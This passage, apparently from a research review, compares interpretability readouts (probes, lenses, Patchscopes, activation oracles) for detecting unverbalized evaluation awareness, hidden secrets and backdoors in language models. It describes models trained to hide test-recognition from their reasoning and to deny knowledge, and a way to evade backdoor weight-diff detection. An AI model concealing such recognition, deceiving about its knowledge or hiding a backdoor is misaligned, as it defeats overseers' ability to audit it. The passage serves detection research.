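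The wellbeing probe may be following tone, because the instructions for the happy responses said that happiness "should show mostly in phrasing and cadence". If the wellbeing score falls over ten turns, the model's state may have changed, or the conversation may only have become more practical. Martorell and Bianchi accept that the probes may measure expressed feeling, but argue that a rating is a poor measure of that feeling if it doesn't even follow what the model expressed in its last reply. Their argument is reasonable if the rating is meant to describe the reply, but less so if it is meant to describe a state that the reply doesn't express.

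Several kinds of evidence would help decide between them:

- Texts in which tone and state come apart, such as a cheerful letter that the model writes for a fictional character. If the wellbeing score rises as much as it does when the model has instructions to be happy, the probe is measuring tone.
- The same question with the scale reversed, so that 9 means least happy. A rating that reports a state should reverse too, whereas a habit of choosing high digits would not.
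- Steering every rating along every probe's direction. A specific rating should respond most to its own.
- Predictions of the rating by another model that sees only the transcript. If these are as accurate as predictions from the model's vectors, the rating gives no evidence of access to an internal state.
- Behaviour that played no part in building the probe, such as whether a model with a low interest score leaves a conversation sooner when it has the option. The better measure should predict this more accurately.
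- A state that researchers have set themselves, as in the preference experiment. They could then score the rating and the probe separately against the known answer.

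## Three methods tested on a model with a known hidden label

We can't check readouts of evaluation awareness in an ordinary model, just as we can't check readouts of happiness, because nobody knows what the model represented when it read a given prompt. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a variant of the open model Qwen3.5-27B that prints a section sign in its response when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. This marker gave them a known answer to check readouts against. They tried to predict it from the model's vectors with probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, and none of the three was reliable.

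### Labels from datasets and from questions

The easiest way to label a prompt as evaluation or deployment is by its source. Manek, for example, counted synthetic test questions as evaluation and real user requests as deployment. But a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and some real users test models, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training).

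Researchers can also ask the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked two versions of Claude after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. It also recorded how often they mentioned being tested without a question. Donnelly and colleagues cite the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
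| Mentioned being evaluated unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model remarked unprompted that it was being tested about a fifth as often as the older one, but when asked, it recognised tests more than three times as often. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes Anthropic as calling its own measure of unprompted remarks "confounded" for this reason. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had already analysed earlier models' tendency and ability to tell evaluation from deployment.

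Neither row shows what happened while the model was working on the original prompt. The question may make a model consider a possibility it hadn't considered before, and a detection rate could also be higher because the model is more willing to call any transcript a test. Unprompted remarks avoid both problems, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Putting a vector into another prompt

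Activation oracles developed from a simpler method that needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, let a language model describe a vector by moving it into a different prompt:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the vector at one layer and position.
2. If necessary, convert the vector to another format, for example when a different model will read it.
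3. Run a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one and let the model continue the text.

The logit lens is the special case in which the saved vector goes straight to the last layer without any conversion.

In one example, the second prompt listed a few subjects with short descriptions and ended with the placeholder. The saved vectors came from the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the vector from layer 1 or 2, a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales when given the one from layer 5, and Diana herself when given the one from layer 6. The vector at "Wales" evidently represented more of the name in later layers.

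Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with probes on 12 kinds of fact in the model GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six, including a country's typical food (63.8% against 5.1%) and currency (51.0% against 17.7%), and the probes did on one. The setup favoured Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of receiving layer, whereas the probe gave only one answer. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples.

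The paper acknowledges that the model receiving the vector can also add information that the vector doesn't contain. If the saved vector contains only "France" and the second prompt is a request for the capital of X, the model may well answer "Paris".

### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers without labels often check one readout against another. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied when nine models settle on an answer while writing out their reasoning. They applied the logit lens after each step and counted a model as committed once the right answer had a probability above 0.3. In only 61.9% of steps did this measure match whether the written reasoning had already stated the answer. To validate the lens, they compared it with Patchscopes, which agreed with it on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer.

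Each verdict is either yes or no, so when the two methods disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They disagree on 24.4% of steps at middle depth. Their average accuracy there is therefore between 12.2%, if both are wrong on every step where they agree, and 87.8%, if both are right on all of those steps.

In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes finds the answer and the logit lens doesn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, but false positives from Patchscopes would also produce this result, perhaps because the model worked out the answer after receiving the vector. At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's output, yet Patchscopes disagrees with it on a quarter of the steps, which suggests that the two methods measure different things.

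The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four further tests. This agreement adds little independent support because both lenses use the same unembedding.

### Activation oracles

An untrained model has never had to interpret a vector from another prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, therefore trained copies of several models to answer questions about such vectors. To use an oracle, a researcher goes through these steps:

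1. Run the model under study and save its vectors at one layer, from one or more positions.
2. Write a prompt that gives the layer number, one question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved vector v to the vector h at the corresponding placeholder, scaled to the length of h.
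4. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

The formula for the third step is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For example, if h = (3, 4), its length is 5. A saved vector v = (0, 20) has length 20, so the formula shortens it to (0, 5) and gives h′ = (3, 9). The formula therefore adds vectors from different layers at the same strength relative to h, but the oracle receives no information about their original lengths.

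The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after those that produced the saved vectors. The two sets of tokens never overlapped, so the oracle could not succeed simply by reconstructing its input.

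Barez and colleagues' warning about answers inferred from reconstructed text still applies. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models they had fine-tuned on biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. They also answer when they have little information, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty.

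Developers already use activation oracles in safety assessments. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

### A model that marks its own prompts

Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to print the marker when it recognises an evaluation, and to mention neither the marker nor the evaluation in its written reasoning. Across 16 datasets, the share of reasoning texts that called a question test-like fell from 10.1% to 3.4%, and the share that said the user was testing the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The marker appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and in 14.8% of responses to WildChat, a collection of real user requests.

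For the test, they saved vectors at 11 points, from the start of the user's message to shortly after the start of the response, and always before the marker. They built every method on the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B, so that none could learn what the section sign means:

- Four of the ten probes came from contrasting statements, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six came from sentences in the original model's reasoning that did or didn't mention a test.
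- The 22 J-lens readouts measured how much probability the lens gave to a list of words, averaged over the middle layers. Some subtracted the result for a second list.
- The oracle had to say whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. Its score was the difference between the logits of the two answers. Varying the layer, the wording and the order of the answers gave 18 readouts.

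An AUC then measured how well each score separated the responses with a marker from those without one. All three methods did best at the last token before the model starts to reason. The table gives the results at that token for the best readout of each method and for the J-lens with the word list that Anthropic's researchers published. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, EvalAwareBench consists of harmful requests with or without added signs of a test, and Triggers consists of harmful tasks that hint at an artificial environment.

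| Dataset | Best probe | J-lens, published list | J-lens, best list | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH results provide little evidence about evaluation awareness, because every prompt in that dataset begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Any score that distinguishes the two formats will do well. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the better J-lens readout and 0.562 for the oracle.

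Selection also inflates these figures, since they come from the best of many readouts. Donnelly and colleagues tested 12 neutral directions at the same position, choosing the layer in the same way as for the probes. The 95th-percentile score for these directions had a median of 0.692 across datasets, so a lucky neutral direction could do at least as well as the best probe, which scored 0.661.

The two J-lens columns show how much the result depends on the choice of words. The published list contains only "fictional" and "simulation", which suit a staged scenario such as the blackmail test on Claude. The better readout used a long list that included "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", and subtracted the result for words such as "customer" and "real". It scored 0.821 on WildChat, which is the best evidence in the table that a readout can work, because the prompts are real user requests and don't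 share the two openings of BBH. But the same readout did no better than guessing on Triggers.

The oracle's training added little. Without it, the best of the 18 readouts, chosen again, had a median of 0.580, compared with 0.632 for the trained oracle. The trained oracle's best readout had a median of 0.362 without the training, so it mostly ranked the responses the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would have given 0.638. The untrained copy therefore separated the two groups about as well as the oracle did, but the labels were needed to know which way to read its answers.

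Readings from later positions were no better. In the middle of the reasoning, most scores on WildChat and Triggers were close to 0.5. Scores from the response are tentative because they exclude every case where the marker has already appeared.

### Is the marker a fair label?

How often the marker appears depends strongly on what the model is told about its situation. The table shows the share of responses with a marker, with and without a statement about evaluation in the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation).

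| Dataset | No statement | "Undergoing capability evaluation" | "Not currently being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated companies) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The last column is good evidence that the marker isn't just a response to multiple-choice questions, because one sentence removes it while the questions stay the same. The last row shows a serious gap, because the marker was almost always absent in the simulated companies, even when the model had been told about the evaluation. Its absence there therefore isn't evidence that the model failed to recognise a test. In 13.5% of these cases, the original model had said that it was being tested.

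The marker also captures only one kind of recognition. It appeared on 72.4% of the prompts that the original model had called test-like and on 16.5% of the others. It was less common when the original model had said that the *user* was testing it (10.6%) than when it had not (23.7%). The label therefore means something like "this looks like an exam question". Safety researchers usually worry more about a model that suspects someone is watching its behavior. A probe for that suspicion could work well and still score badly against this label.

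Chance affects the label too. Donnelly and colleagues used one response per prompt because the overall marker rate hardly changes when the model answers again. In eight runs on the same 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. But if every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of a marker in every run, the standard deviation would be

√(0.119 × 0.881 / 200) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

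The rate can therefore be stable even if the marker appears on different prompts each time. If a quarter of the prompts had a 40% chance of a marker and the rest had a 2% chance, the rate would be 11.5% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, close to the actual figures. Even a method that scored each prompt by its exact chance would then reach an AUC of only 0.85. On BBH, the same calculation predicts a standard deviation of 3.4 points if all prompts had the same chance of a marker. The actual figure was 1.1, so most of those prompts must get the same label each time.

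A reading taken before the reasoning starts may also be too early. If the model recognises the test halfway through its reasoning, the marker will appear in the response, and a method that correctly found nothing at the start will be scored as wrong.

### What transfer from the original model costs

Donnelly and colleagues fitted none of the methods to the fine-tuned variant itself, and fine-tuning may have moved the directions that the methods rely on. We can't tell from their results how much accuracy the methods lost in the transfer. Transfer can work, since Belrose and colleagues' maps for LLaMA worked almost as well on Vicuna. Karvonen and colleagues also trained their oracles only on the original models before applying them to fine-tuned copies.

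One remedy would be to train a probe on the marker in some datasets and test it on others. If this probe succeeded where the transferred probes failed, the vectors would contain the information, and the earlier failure would be due to the transfer or the original probes' training examples. If it also failed, a noisy label or recognition that comes later would be more likely causes.

The restriction seems unnecessarily strict for the J-lens. Because the J-lens needs no labels, an auditor with access to a suspicious model could fit the lens to that model directly. Repeating the test with the same word lists and a lens fitted to the variant would show whether the 0.717 understates the method's performance.

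Steering shows that at least one of the transferred directions still influences the variant. The direction from 16 pairs of contrasting statements had an AUC of 0.477 on WildChat, which is no better than guessing. Yet adding it to the vectors raised the marker rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.9%. The focus ratings in Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern.

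### Models with one fixed secret

Readouts have done better on models that hide the same thing in every conversation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one group of models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They trained another group to answer as if they knew the user's gender but deny knowing it. They also trained a model to follow an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. That model's secret could vary, but the prompt always contained it.

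A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and guessed the secret, with or without the output of a readout. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and similar methods improved its guesses in most cases. Readings from the models before they had learned any secret generally didn't help, which shows that the useful information came from the training.

When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the researchers did better with a simpler method than with the readouts. They began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, which gave the auditor a success rate above 90% for the user's gender and the encoded instruction. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the readouts did worse on these prompts because a model can refuse without using its secret, so the vectors may not contain it. Activation oracles later named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with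 4% for the earlier readouts, and identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

These tasks are easier than the marker test in one important respect, because a readout doesn't have to distinguish one prompt from another. If a model always hides the word "gold", a readout that returns "gold" on every prompt is always right. On the marker test, a readout that returned "evaluation" on every prompt would have an AUC of 0.5.

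Training a model to keep a single secret can also leave unusually clear traces. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This biased the vectors towards the secret and made the readouts unrealistically effective at finding the word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

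### Backdoors and control models

A backdoor is also a fixed property of a model, although the behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for backdoors in variants of Qwen3.5-4B by comparing them with the original model. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the variant's, finds the directions in which the difference writes most strongly into the residual stream, and translates these into tokens with the J++-lens. This lens refines the J-lens by averaging the derivatives separately for groups of similar vectors and giving more weight to the groups that produce useful readings.

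A word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. This is a much better result than any in the marker test, but the task is easier because the method has to find only what changed in the model, not which prompts the change matters on. Scoring also requires knowing the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would see only the lists of tokens and would have to recognise the important one.

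An attacker can also evade the weight comparison by reordering the hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks, which hides the backdoor without changing the model's behaviour. Methods that compare the two models' vectors or outputs on ordinary text still find the backdoor, but they fail if the training penalises any trace of it on prompts without the trigger. No single method in the study withstood both kinds of evasion.

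Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. In one case, a method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to recognize the trigger during training.

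The marker test could use a similar control. A second variant would print the section sign on exam-style questions without having learned any connection between the sign and evaluation. If the probes, the J-lens and the oracle predicted both markers equally well, they would be detecting the style of the question.
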